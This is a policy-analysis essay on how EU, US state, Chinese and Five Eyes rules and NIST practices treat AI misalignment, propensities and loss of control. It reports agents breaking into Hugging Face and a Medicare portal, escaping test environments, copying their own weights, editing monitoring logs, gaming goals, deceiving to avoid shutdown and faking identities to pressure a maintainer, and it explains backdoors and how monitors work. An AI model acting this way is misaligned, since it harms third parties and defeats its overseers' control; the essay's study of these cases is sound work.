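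Test results are also harder to compare than components. Two honest vendors would list the same library the same way, but they could report very different rates of specification gaming if they designed different tests. A buyer would need a description of the test, and preferably the means to repeat it. The British requirement to re-run evaluations could help, although a city council may not have staff with the skills to do so.

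Regulators can enforce this kind of documentation. Since 2023, US law has required makers of certain medical devices to submit an SBOM, and the Food and Drug Administration may refuse to accept an application if the SBOM is inadequate. A similar rule that also required propensity results would raise misalignment to the fourth level of attention, at least for the products it covered.

Even an ordinary component list would be useful once someone discovered that a model had a bad tendency. Morgan Lewis points out that companies can use a list to find the systems affected by a compromised model or a tainted dataset. They could search the same way if nobody had compromised the model. If the furniture vendor's base model turned out to game its objectives, buyers of other agents built on it could see from the lineage field that they should test theirs too.

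### Backdoors and the Pentagon's label

A *backdoor* makes a model behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Suppose two agents each pay any invoice that contains the words "final reminder", without checking it. A fraudster planted examples in the first agent's training data to produce this behaviour. The second agent learned it from the data of clerks who tended to pay such invoices in a hurry. Both agents lose the same money, but only the first has a backdoor, because someone planted its behaviour deliberately.

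Officials give the first agent far more attention. The British guide lists backdoors as a threat, and NIST's AI centre is required to look for them in adversaries' systems. The second agent would belong among the uncompromised models in NIST's request, and a bill of materials would describe its habit as, at most, a "known limitation".

It matters whether someone planted the behaviour, because a fraudster may have poisoned other datasets, and investigators who trace the first one can warn everyone who used it. ETSI requires developers to record where they obtained public training data because they often discover poisoning only after training, if at all. A hash is less useful here because it reveals tampering after release, whereas a backdoor from poisoned data is already in the file when the developer computes the hash.

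The cause matters much less for testing. An evaluator could send each agent a thousand pairs of invoices that differ only in whether they contain the phrase, and would find the same fault in both agents. Government spending on backdoor detection may therefore also help people find tendencies that nobody planted. But if a contract required vendors to disclose only backdoors, the second vendor could stay silent. A better contract would require vendors to disclose any known trigger that makes an agent skip its checks, whatever its cause.

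In early 2026 the Pentagon used the language of supply chains for a different purpose, when it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". US defence procurement law defines this as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. But the dispute was about contract terms. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon was therefore objecting to a supplier that set limits on its customer, and had not found that someone had tampered with Claude or that Claude pursued goals of its own. The case is faintly connected to propensity, since a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests and a customer may regard the refusals as a defect. But a model that refuses for this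 reason is doing what its developer intended, and a list of components would not help to settle whether the developer or the customer should decide what the model refuses.

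## Laws that name propensities and loss of control

Most of the officials discussed so far were writing about computer security, whereas the European Union, California and New York wrote laws to regulate the most powerful AI models, with cybersecurity as one duty among several. These laws give more attention to misalignment and loss of control than the security guides do, as would be expected if security vocabulary crowds out those risks. But the laws also address different companies, and lawmakers borrowed some security concepts to write them.

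### Cybersecurity in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes cybersecurity duties in two main places. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure. Its security rules concern outsiders who try to change what a system does, for example by poisoning its training data. Its robustness rules also cover errors and faults, which can occur without an attacker. But Article 15 does not mention misalignment, and a screening system that has learned to prefer polished writing to relevant experience may have no fault in the ordinary sense.

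*For Policy's Sake*, a LessWrong post by a lawyer who gives feedback on EU rules, treats Article 15 as the Act's core security duty and complains that regulators often put safety and security into "one conceptual bucket". The lawyer had met many policymakers who thought of alignment as a kind of security ideal. This is one person's impression, and the post itself blurs safety and security. It defines security as protection from malicious people, but its examples include stopping agents from copying themselves.

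Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets four duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory text, connects the last duty with attacks, theft and accidental leaks.

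Article 55 doesn't mention misalignment either, but Recital 110 refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recitals don't create duties, but people use them to interpret the duties in the articles. Anyone explaining how to comply with Article 55 therefore had a reason to cover misalignment as a systemic risk, without having to present it as a security problem.

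### How the EU Code came to define loss of control

The European Commission's AI Office chose independent experts to write that explanation, a voluntary code of practice. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*, so the drafters knew the research on loss of control well.

The initial consultation drew 427 submissions. According to DLA Piper (2024), a law firm, nearly a thousand stakeholders were due to discuss the first draft, and a survey on it later received 354 responses. The wording changed with each version:

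- In November 2024, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024), in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gave misalignment as an example of an unintentional risk. Their list of systemic risks included loss of control, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised as an inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI.
- In December 2024, Oliver and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* renamed the risk "loss of human oversight". It added examples such as models that evade oversight or tend to "deceive".
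- By March 2025, when the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared, "loss of control" was back, as one of four risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model had to assess.
- In July 2025, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, defined it as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They listed misalignment, deception and resistance to goal modification among the possible causes.

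The second draft's notes on its list of risks don't explain why the name changed. The final definition is clearer than the earlier ones because it specifies what people would no longer be able to do. It also applies even when there is no attacker.

The submission totals don't show how many participants wanted loss of control on the list, but some opponents of listing it published their reasons. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights group, called the concept vague and short of evidence. It also argued that developers would prioritise whatever the Code listed, so work on speculative risks such as loss of control could crowd out work on bias and invasions of privacy.

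The second draft of the Code listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among five systemic risks. The final Code lists only four and leaves out discrimination, mentioning non-discrimination as one of many further topics for developers to consider. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups warned that leaving out some risks while including loss of control could mislead developers about their duties. They rejected the argument that companies building products on a model are better placed to deal with the omitted risks.

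It is unclear whether loss of control displaced discrimination. The final Code requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. That requirement could have excluded discrimination even if nobody had proposed loss of control.

Hugging Face objected for a different reason. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, it called cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of the four risks and worried that the list would shut out smaller developers. CDT Europe had doubted the evidence even for cyber offence. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face. People regained control, so the incident was not loss of control in the strict sense, but it makes that risk harder to dismiss as academic speculation.

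### Propensities come second to capabilities

The final Code lists ten propensities, including misalignment with human intent, "power-seeking" and collusion with other AI systems. The second draft's list included "lack of reliability and security". Samwald and colleagues kept lack of reliability on the list but moved security weaknesses to a separate list about a model's circumstances, which separates what a model tends to do from how well its developer protects it.

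Before releasing a model, a developer that follows the Code has to describe the model's propensities in a report to the AI Office. It also has to evaluate "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances include the tools a model can use. The "and/or" may allow a developer to test mainly capabilities. In its summary of the Code, CSET gives the tendency to hallucinate as an example of a propensity. That tendency is easier to test for than a tendency to seek power.

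Propensities matter even less in the decision to release a model. The developer sets "tiers" of risk and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must define these tiers by capability, and "may additionally incorporate" propensities. Suppose two models are equally able to disable their monitoring, but one tries to do so in 1% of test runs and the other in 40%. A developer could put both in the same tier and still comply with the tier requirement, although it would also have to estimate the overall risk. Because the developer chooses the tiers, the Code only partly meets Khlaaf and Myers West's demand that someone other than technologists decide which risks are acceptable.

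Cybersecurity vocabulary is probably not the cause of this, because the same drafters gave loss of control its own detailed definition. A more likely reason is that developers have more experience measuring capabilities than propensities. Security guides may neglect propensity partly for the same reason.

### Models as insiders

The drafters wrote "risk modelling" instead of "threat modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. But they defined "insider threats" to include hostile operations by AI models. They also told developers to protect against models that sabotage their work or copy their own weights out of secure storage (*self-exfiltration*).

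Their main measure against self-exfiltration is to run models in sandboxes. The other measures against insider threats fit models less well. Background checks and staff training are for people, and the measure against sabotage, checking training data for tampering, would miss a bad tendency that nobody planted.

The security concept affected incident reporting more. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death, and fifteen to report other serious harm to people, property or the environment. These deadlines follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which closely resemble EU rules for medical devices. This fits Guo and Zhang's argument that the EU treats AI as a product to certify.

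Under the Act, a serious incident involves harm such as injury or damage to property. The Code adds a five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes self-exfiltration. A developer would therefore have to report a model that copied its weights to a rented server, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. This is one of the clearest cases of expression, since a security category brings an early stage of loss of control under a reporting deadline. If the model instead rewrote its shutdown script without copying itself elsewhere, none of the four deadlines would clearly apply.

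Most leading Western developers signed the Code and Meta refused, but Article 55 binds them all. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls followed on 2 August 2026.

### California's four kinds of incident

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier" developers, which train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and sets stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Supporters included a large trade union and several groups worried that AI could "go rogue", according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

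Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four ways:

| Wording | Type | What must have happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | Theft or intrusion | Death or bodily injury |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model" | Loss of control | Death or bodily injury |
| A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring | Deception of the developer | A material increase in catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception |
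| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Misuse, loss of control or autonomous crime | Harm from a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage |

Only the clause on theft depends on whether someone had authorisation, so the other three clauses avoid the problem that "lawful authority" creates in the US federal definition of a security incident. The law doesn't define "loss of control", but its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which can happen without an attacker.

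Of the four clauses, the deception clause comes closest to describing a propensity. Suppose a model that helps write its developer's code gives itself more access and edits the monitoring logs to hide this. The developer may have to report this even if nobody is harmed. The developer would not have to report the same behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, but might have to if the behaviour appeared unexpectedly in a test of something else.

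Legislators narrowed the other clauses late in the process. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that amendments added the condition that theft or loss of control must result in death or bodily injury, and a California Legislature analysis says the clauses were reduced to incidents that "actually result in harm". AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says reporting is meant to let governments intervene before incidents become catastrophic. The amendments partly defeat that purpose, because a developer that loses control of a model may not have to report it until the model injures someone. But they added the same condition to theft, so they aren't evidence that legislators took intruders more seriously than uncontrolled models.

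An earlier version of the law would also have made developers disclose whether they could still shut down their models, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The enacted list of disclosures omits this, but the law does require large developers to describe how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" when they use it internally. As in Europe, though, developers base their thresholds for catastrophic risk on a model's capabilities.

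### What California took from cyber incident reporting

The reporting system resembles the one Congress created for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in a 2022 law. That law sets deadlines of 72 hours for serious incidents and 24 hours for ransom payments, names CISA as the agency that receives reports, and exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests. SB 53 has the same three elements:

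- **Deadlines.** Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- **A designated agency.** Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which handles disasters such as wildfires and houses the state's cybersecurity centre. An earlier version had sent them to the Attorney General, according to another California Legislature analysis.
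- **Confidentiality.** The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

Legislators could have taken parts of the design from other fields, such as aviation, but overall it resembles data breach reporting. The same procedure covers loss of control, deception and the theft of model weights, so it doesn't itself favour risks that involve an attacker.

Confidentiality makes it hard to tell how well this works. The office doesn't have to publish anonymised totals until January 2027, so outsiders don't yet know whether developers have reported any deception. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, the state can defer to federal reporting rules that are at least as strict. The October 2026 federal practices on control incidents are advice,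 so they probably wouldn't qualify.

### New York's broader definition

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, had a broader definition of a "safety incident". Besides critical harm itself, it listed four kinds of event that developers had to report if they showed an increased risk of such harm:

1. A model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user".
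2. The theft, unauthorised access, accidental release or "escape" of model weights.
3. A critical failure of technical or administrative controls.
4. Unauthorised use of a model.

The theft and unauthorised-use clauses mainly concerned intruders and misusers, although the word "escape" suggests that a model could also take its own weights. The clause on autonomous behaviour covered some forms of loss of control and didn't require death or injury. The law had no separate clause for deceiving the developer, but a model that disabled its monitoring might have caused a critical failure of controls. In some ways, its clauses came closer than California's law to the later federal category of control incidents, which also begins with actions that nobody instructed.

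While the bill awaited a decision, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, noted that New York's governor can ask for amendments and might use them to bring the two states' laws closer together. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that largely followed California's model. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours and planned a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

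The broad clause on autonomous behaviour therefore never came into force. The main pressure on it seems to have come from companies that wanted consistency between states, rather than from a preference for security terms.

### China's single word for safety and security

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is the most useful case for distinguishing the vocabulary regulators use from the risks they address, because a cybersecurity body issued it and it still covers misaligned systems. The first version, which the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued in 2024, warned that AI might in future acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance and creates no legal duties.

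Its title uses the broad word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". In Guo and Zhang's network of terms from Chinese policy texts, *anquan* had the most connections, with links to about 29% of the other terms. The best-connected terms in the EU and US networks were "high risk" and "risk". This may be weak evidence about Chinese priorities, because a word that covers the meanings of two English words will naturally have more connections.

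Chinese officials can still make the distinction by writing *wangluo anquan* when they mean cybersecurity in particular. But they can't exclude accidents from a document just by putting *anquan* in the title, whereas British officials could publish a code on "cyber security" and rule out safety as a separate subject. The distinction therefore seems to have less effect in China on whether a document covers loss of control. The drawback of a broad term is that loss of control shares the document with harmful online content and risks to social stability.

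### The texts on the four levels

| Text | Highest level for loss of control | Highest level for misalignment and other propensities | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | None | None | Covers faults and attacks only |
| AI Act, Article 55 | None by name | None by name | Its general duty on systemic risk can cover both |
| EU Code of Practice | Attached to a duty, through Article 55 | Attached to a duty, through Article 55 | Risk tiers can ignore propensities |
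| California's SB 53 | Attached to a duty | Attached to a duty, for deception only | Loss of control must cause death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Attached to a duty | Attached to a duty, for uninstructed behaviour | Amended before it took effect |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Attached to a duty | Attached to a duty, for deception only | Not in force until January 2027 |
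| China's Framework 2.0 | Defined without an attacker, with general advice on human control | Defined without an attacker, for power-seeking and self-copying | Voluntary |

The EU Code and the state laws clearly score higher than the British code and NIST's request for information. The British code never mentions misalignment, and NIST's request did little more than name it. But even a duty that scores well can apply rarely. The coding agent's actions at PocketOS would not count as a critical safety incident in California, because deleting a rental company's database injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion.

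### Developers and deployers

The laws may score higher because they address companies that can retrain a model or test it for months before release. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, the leaders of the Code's drafting groups said they wrote the safety chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. SB 53's thresholds also limit it to a few developers. A city council that buys an agent to order furniture can do little about the agent's goals, so officials who write for councils have good reason to focus on permissions, whichever vocabulary they use.

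We can check this by comparing texts with similar audiences. The security and safety parts of the EU Code address the same developers, and the security part counts models among the possible insiders, so security vocabulary did not keep misaligned models out when the drafters already had them in mind. Article 15 of the AI Act addresses makers of high-risk systems instead of frontier developers, and it doesn't mention misalignment even though the Act began with product safety. Both comparisons suggest that vocabulary matters less than the scores imply, but Article 15 is weaker evidence because the Commission first proposed it in 2021, before agents were in common use.

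The British code also addresses developers, who could have tested their models for misalignment, yet officials removed the requirement to check that models "perform as intended", so the code's audience can't explain the omission. Those officials were writing only about security, while a law required the EU drafters to assess systemic risks of every kind. What the drafters were asked to cover probably explains more of the difference between the two codes than audience or terminology does.

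## What security agencies wrote about misaligned agents in 2026

In 2026 several agencies that specialise in security wrote about misaligned agents three times: in a guide in May, a public notice in August and a set of practices for AI developers in October. British officials, by contrast, left misalignment out of a code that they had limited to security.

### The Five Eyes guide

On 1 May, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance) released the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide for organisations that build, sell or use AI agents. The agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, not as a separate discipline. They reason that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems" and face many of the same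 threats as other software.

This is a good reason to use the same defences against attackers, since a stolen access key is dangerous whether it belongs to an agent or a backup program. There is less support for treating misalignment as an ordinary IT problem, because a backup program, unlike an agent, doesn't look for its own way to meet a target.

The agencies' list of risks is much broader than this argument suggests. It includes a group of "behaviour risks", and three of the four topics in that group don't need an attacker:

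- **Goal misalignment.** An agent may find a shortcut that technically achieves its goal but defeats the purpose. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarting it. They call this specification gaming.
- **Deceptive behaviour.** An agent may act differently when it is under evaluation. Some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception", such as misrepresenting their actions to avoid a shutdown.
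- **Emergent capabilities.** An agent may develop abilities that its designers did not plan, or combine its tools in ways they did not foresee.

Misalignment thus received at least the second level of attention, a definition that doesn't involve an attacker, in a document that treats AI security as part of cybersecurity. This is strong evidence that classifying AI security this way does not by itself exclude misalignment.

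The examples are more conventional, and most involve an attacker. Each group of risks has an illustrative scenario. In the one for behaviour risks, an organisation gives an agent broad access so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs" too, and the agent does both. The agent is badly secured but not misaligned, because it does exactly what someone asked. The uptime example would have illustrated misalignment better. Attackers are also central to the privilege and configuration scenarios. The structural scenario begins with a design flaw but later involves a tool that is "malicious or misconfigured", and only the accountability scenario has no hint of an attack.

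The agencies also use two familiar terms narrowly in the guide. They describe an agent as an insider threat when an attacker has compromised it, which leaves out Mallah's "synthetic insider", an agent that pursues the wrong goal by itself. Their passage on "rogue agents" is likewise about agents compromised through, for example, stolen credentials or supply-chain tampering, not misaligned ones.

CISA's announcement of the guide (2026) mentioned privilege escalation, "emergent behaviors" and accountability gaps, but not misalignment or deception, which the guide also covers.

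### Testing the recommendations on the uptime agent

The guide contains well over a hundred recommendations. Many were written for attacks, some limit damage whatever its cause, and a few address misalignment directly. The agencies' own uptime agent is a useful test case, because it meets its target by leaving the system unpatched:

| Recommendation | Effect on the uptime agent |
|---|---|
| Use adversarial testing to detect specification gaming, with security constraints alongside performance goals | Detects the problem if testers score patching as well as uptime |
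| Compare the agent's active objectives with an approved baseline, to detect "goal drift" | Misses it, because the objective is still uptime |
| Flag differences between the agent's stated intentions and its behaviour | Detects it only if the agent hides what it is doing |
| Write explicit "do-not-do" rules | Prevents it if someone thought to forbid disabling updates |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Prevents it if the operator counts a change to the update settings as high-impact |
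| Make the agent prove that it is running unmodified code | Misses it, because nobody modified the code |

The test for specification gaming is the most important of these for misalignment. It raises the risk to the third level of attention, where a text supplies a test or control, and it addresses the agent's behaviour before deployment. Goal-drift monitoring helps less because it suits an agent that abandons its assigned goal rather than one that pursues it badly.

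Other recommendations come close to propensity testing. The agencies want evaluators to vary the timing of a test and the presence of other agents, which could reveal an agent that behaves well only in some circumstances. They also suggest drawing several responses to the same prompt and selecting the best (best-of-*N* sampling). If an agent would try a particular trick in 1% of its responses, an evaluator who draws 100 has a 63% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The method is therefore good at finding out what an agent might do, but to learn how often the agent does it, the evaluator would have to count all the responses instead of keeping the best one.

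The agencies also recommend regularly testing whether agents can get past guardrails, monitors and human reviewers. These tests measure ability rather than propensity. The agencies' stated reason for the wider group of tests that includes them is that unusual performance "could indicate compromise".

One of the agencies' more promising recommendations is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers start with the losses an organisation wants to avoid and map who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask whether each control action would be unsafe if it didn't occur, occurred when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time, lasted too long or stopped too soon. For the uptime agent, one action is restarting a server. An engineer who asks what happens if the restart never comes will soon identify the missing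 security updates, without assuming an attacker or knowing anything about the agent's goals. The agencies recommend using STPA for safety and security together.

The agencies' bluntest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If organisations followed it, a misaligned agent could do little damage however often it misbehaved. But many companies were already using agents for riskier or more sensitive work. They would need a plan for when something went wrong, and the guide's advice on incident response is to prepare for "agent compromise".

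### The gym-booking case

On 10 August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The next day the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice that presented the case as an example of the guide's "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour risks" and explained specification gaming to the public.

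Officials emphasised the conflict between the assistant's shortcut and its user's intention. They could have described the case without these terms and treated the assistant as an unusual kind of hacker, since an unauthorised change to a booking record damages its integrity. Their choice is good evidence of expression, because a cybersecurity agency already had terms for misalignment in its guidance and applied them to a real case within a day.

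The advice that follows fits the problem less well. The agency advised individuals to limit agents to low-risk tasks and review what they do, and online services to scan their software for weaknesses and check who is using it. Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task for the person who asks for it, but the harm here fell on a stranger who lost a place on a waiting list. Reviewing each step might have helped, though few people would want an assistant that needed supervision to book a class.

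The notice has no specific advice for the assistant's developer, who was in the best position to change how it behaves. Officials identified a problem with the agent's goals but recommended safer websites and more careful users. This seems to be partly because the agency wrote the notice for households, businesses and government.

### Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and California's suit

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so by August officials had a much more serious case to consider. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation was scored, and less by stealing the answers. OpenAI later described a related event on 19 July, in which five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's own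 research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

The Five Eyes agencies had partly anticipated this. In their passage on rogue agents, they warned of hidden channels and "large-scale coordinated misbehaviour" that is difficult to contain, but they attributed it to an attacker who compromises one agent and spreads from there. At OpenAI, the agents' apparent interest in the scoring looks more like specification gaming, which the agencies discuss elsewhere in the guide. Their advice on isolation and monitoring would have applied to both causes, but an investigator who followed the rogue-agents passage would have started by looking for an intruder.

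OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and other organisations soon reported similar events. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others, escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. The British government's AI Security Institute also reported an incident in its own tests. According to *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026), an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

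Observers described the events using terms from several fields. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) wrote of "containment failures" and blamed both the laboratories' cybersecurity and government oversight of AI. In *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported experts' fears for government networks. "Accidental breach" is useful because it keeps the security team involved without implying that someone meant to attack.

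Mario Vuksan, co-founder of the software supply-chain security company ReversingLabs, gave a narrower account in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026). He argued that nearly all of the year's agent incidents "ran through the software supply chain". He may be right, and securing the supply chain would be worthwhile. But a company that checks every package still doesn't know why its agents were looking for a way out, and they may find another one. Vuksan's account leaves out what the agents tended to do, even though uncompromised agents had broken into other people's systems that summer.

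Governments could take months to learn of such events. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government therefore did not yet know about the breach when the Australian Signals Directorate published its notice about a gym class. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

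On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Foreseeability is a convenient test for misaligned agents because it depends on what the developer should have expected, so no one has to establish what the agents wanted. The May guide could support such a claim, since it was public two months before the break-in and warned that agents may find loopholes and "bypass system-level instructions". A defendant could reply that a general warning about loopholes is very different from a prediction that hundreds of agents would attack another company.

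### What counts as a control incident

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST's AI centre wrote with the NSA and CISA, appeared on 16 October 2026. It is the first of the three texts to define a type of incident by an agent's own conduct. A control incident, in short, is a significant uninstructed action by an agent that breaks its operator's limits or oversight. It can happen in development, testing or use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation.

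An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it. According to a footnote, NIST and its partners regard a prompt injection as an instruction, so an agent that emails a customer list to a stranger because of a hidden message on a web page has followed an instruction. The same goes for a model that someone has deliberately backdoored. The Five Eyes guide's main illustration of behaviour risk in May was a malicious insider who told the patching agent to delete the logs. That would not have counted as a control incident in October, because the agent was following his instruction.

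Another footnote addresses the definition of a cybersecurity incident that Anthropic had criticised in March. NIST and its partners quote the statutory wording and distinguish cybersecurity incidents from control incidents. In a control incident the AI system is the source, while in a cybersecurity incident a system or information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers without instructions. A control incident can also happen entirely outside computer security, and the agencies mention agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation.

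These examples help with some of the cases the older definition handled badly. The false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a police department looks like unauthorised contact with an outsider. The footnote also mentions an agent "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error", which makes it easier to include Amazon's coding agent Kiro, whose permissions were too broad because of a human mistake. Amazon could still argue that an agent isn't exploiting anything when it uses the access it has been given.

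The gym-booking assistant is harder to fit under the definition, because it broke a limit set by the gym, and the definition covers limits set by the agent's operator. An official could argue that the definition still applies because every user implicitly wants an agent to obey other people's rules, but some users don't, and might be happy to get the class anyway.

Excluding instructed actions also creates a practical problem. When an agent starts copying files to an unknown server, the responder can't yet tell whether it is following a hidden instruction. The responder can apply the statutory definition's clause on broken policies without knowing this, but not the new definition. The agencies reduce the problem a little by saying that injected or backdoored actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident. A sensible organisation would start its response assuming that either category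 might apply, and choose one later for its records.

The agencies also define a *near-miss* as an event that did not become a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment in 500 of 50,000 runs, and its operator's controls stop all but one attempt. A record of incidents alone would show one escape in 50,000 runs, a rate that depends as much on the controls as on the agent. If the operator also logs the 499 blocked attempts, it learns that the agent tries to escape in 1% of runs. Near-miss records can therefore show how often an agent attempts misaligned actions in ordinary work, as long as the operator includes attempts that never came close to succeeding.

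### The ten practices

The practices follow the stages of incident management in NIST's existing guidance, with reporting as a separate stage. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) describes them as meant especially for models not yet released and models with reduced safeguards.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | (1) Design technical controls; (2) get staff and the organisation ready |
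| Detect | (3) Monitor for unexpected activity; (4) check and secure the monitors |
| Respond | (5) Collect and analyse evidence; (6) limit or shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | (7) Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent |
| Report | (8) Coordinate with affected parties; (9) notify government; (10) share information publicly |

Much of the first practice is ordinary security applied to agents. Developers should give an agent only the access it needs, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and build ways to stop it quickly. NIST and its partners go beyond ordinary security when they advise developers to limit communication between agents to prevent "unauthorized coordination", which would have been relevant to the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July. They also tell developers to look for channels through which an agent could copy model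 weights or run a model without supervision. Either action would be an early step towards loss of control, although the agencies label this advice with framework codes for vulnerabilities and network protection.

One item in the first practice comes very close to describing a propensity. The agencies say developers should build their controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", which describes what agents tend to do as well as what they can do. But the agencies use this as an assumption for designing defences. They don't ask developers to find out whether one model exploits such flaws more than another, or to train a model to do it less.

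The second practice includes setting criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses, running drills, opening a channel for reports from outsiders, and using independent auditors. Johnson describes a dispute about who the auditors should be. Critics think that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and want the two companies to hire established cybersecurity firms. Replacing METR with a security firm may improve the testing of sandboxes, but the firm is likely to have less experience of investigating why a model behaves as it does.

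The agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that this had become normal practice in the industry because people could not read through so much data. The warning fits Mallah's argument that an AI supervisor can fall for the same deceptions as a human one. But the volume of data makes the warning difficult to follow, so developers will probably combine fixed rules, AI monitors and human checks on a sample.

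The practices on response and recovery cover evidence, shutdown and containment. Johnson reports that the agencies want senior executives to decide when to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. This could matter for misalignment because stronger containment doesn't change the model. An executive who has to approve the restart can at least ask whether anyone has worked out why the agent tried to escape.

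### What the commenters got

Several parts of the October text closely resemble requests that commenters made to NIST's AI centre in March. Anthropic had asked for a category for agents that do harm without an attacker, and the text now includes one. The Foundation for American Innovation had asked for a standard way to report near-misses, and the agencies have defined the term, but their definition doesn't include a standard reporting format. Many companies had wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks, and the text includes framework codes throughout. Mallah had argued for fixed limits outside the model and for shutdowns that don't wait for a person, and the agencies recommend strict lists of permitted network connections and automated enforcement.

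The new category covers agents that exceed their limits more reliably than agents that misunderstand instructions, so it only partly fits the agents in Anthropic's comment. The agent that put a message in a calendar invitation would fit well if the operator had meant to stop it from sending messages. The agent that deleted 1,185 emails fits poorly, because it had arguably received an instruction to delete them and had broken no limit. The agent that worked out salaries may or may not fit, depending on why the company had kept it out of the personnel system.

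None of the ten headings covers the propensity tests that Mallah wanted over long periods before release, or the reliability measurements that Princeton's researchers proposed. The Box Commons had worried about agents that harm their users while following their operators' rules. The category still excludes such agents because it depends on those rules.

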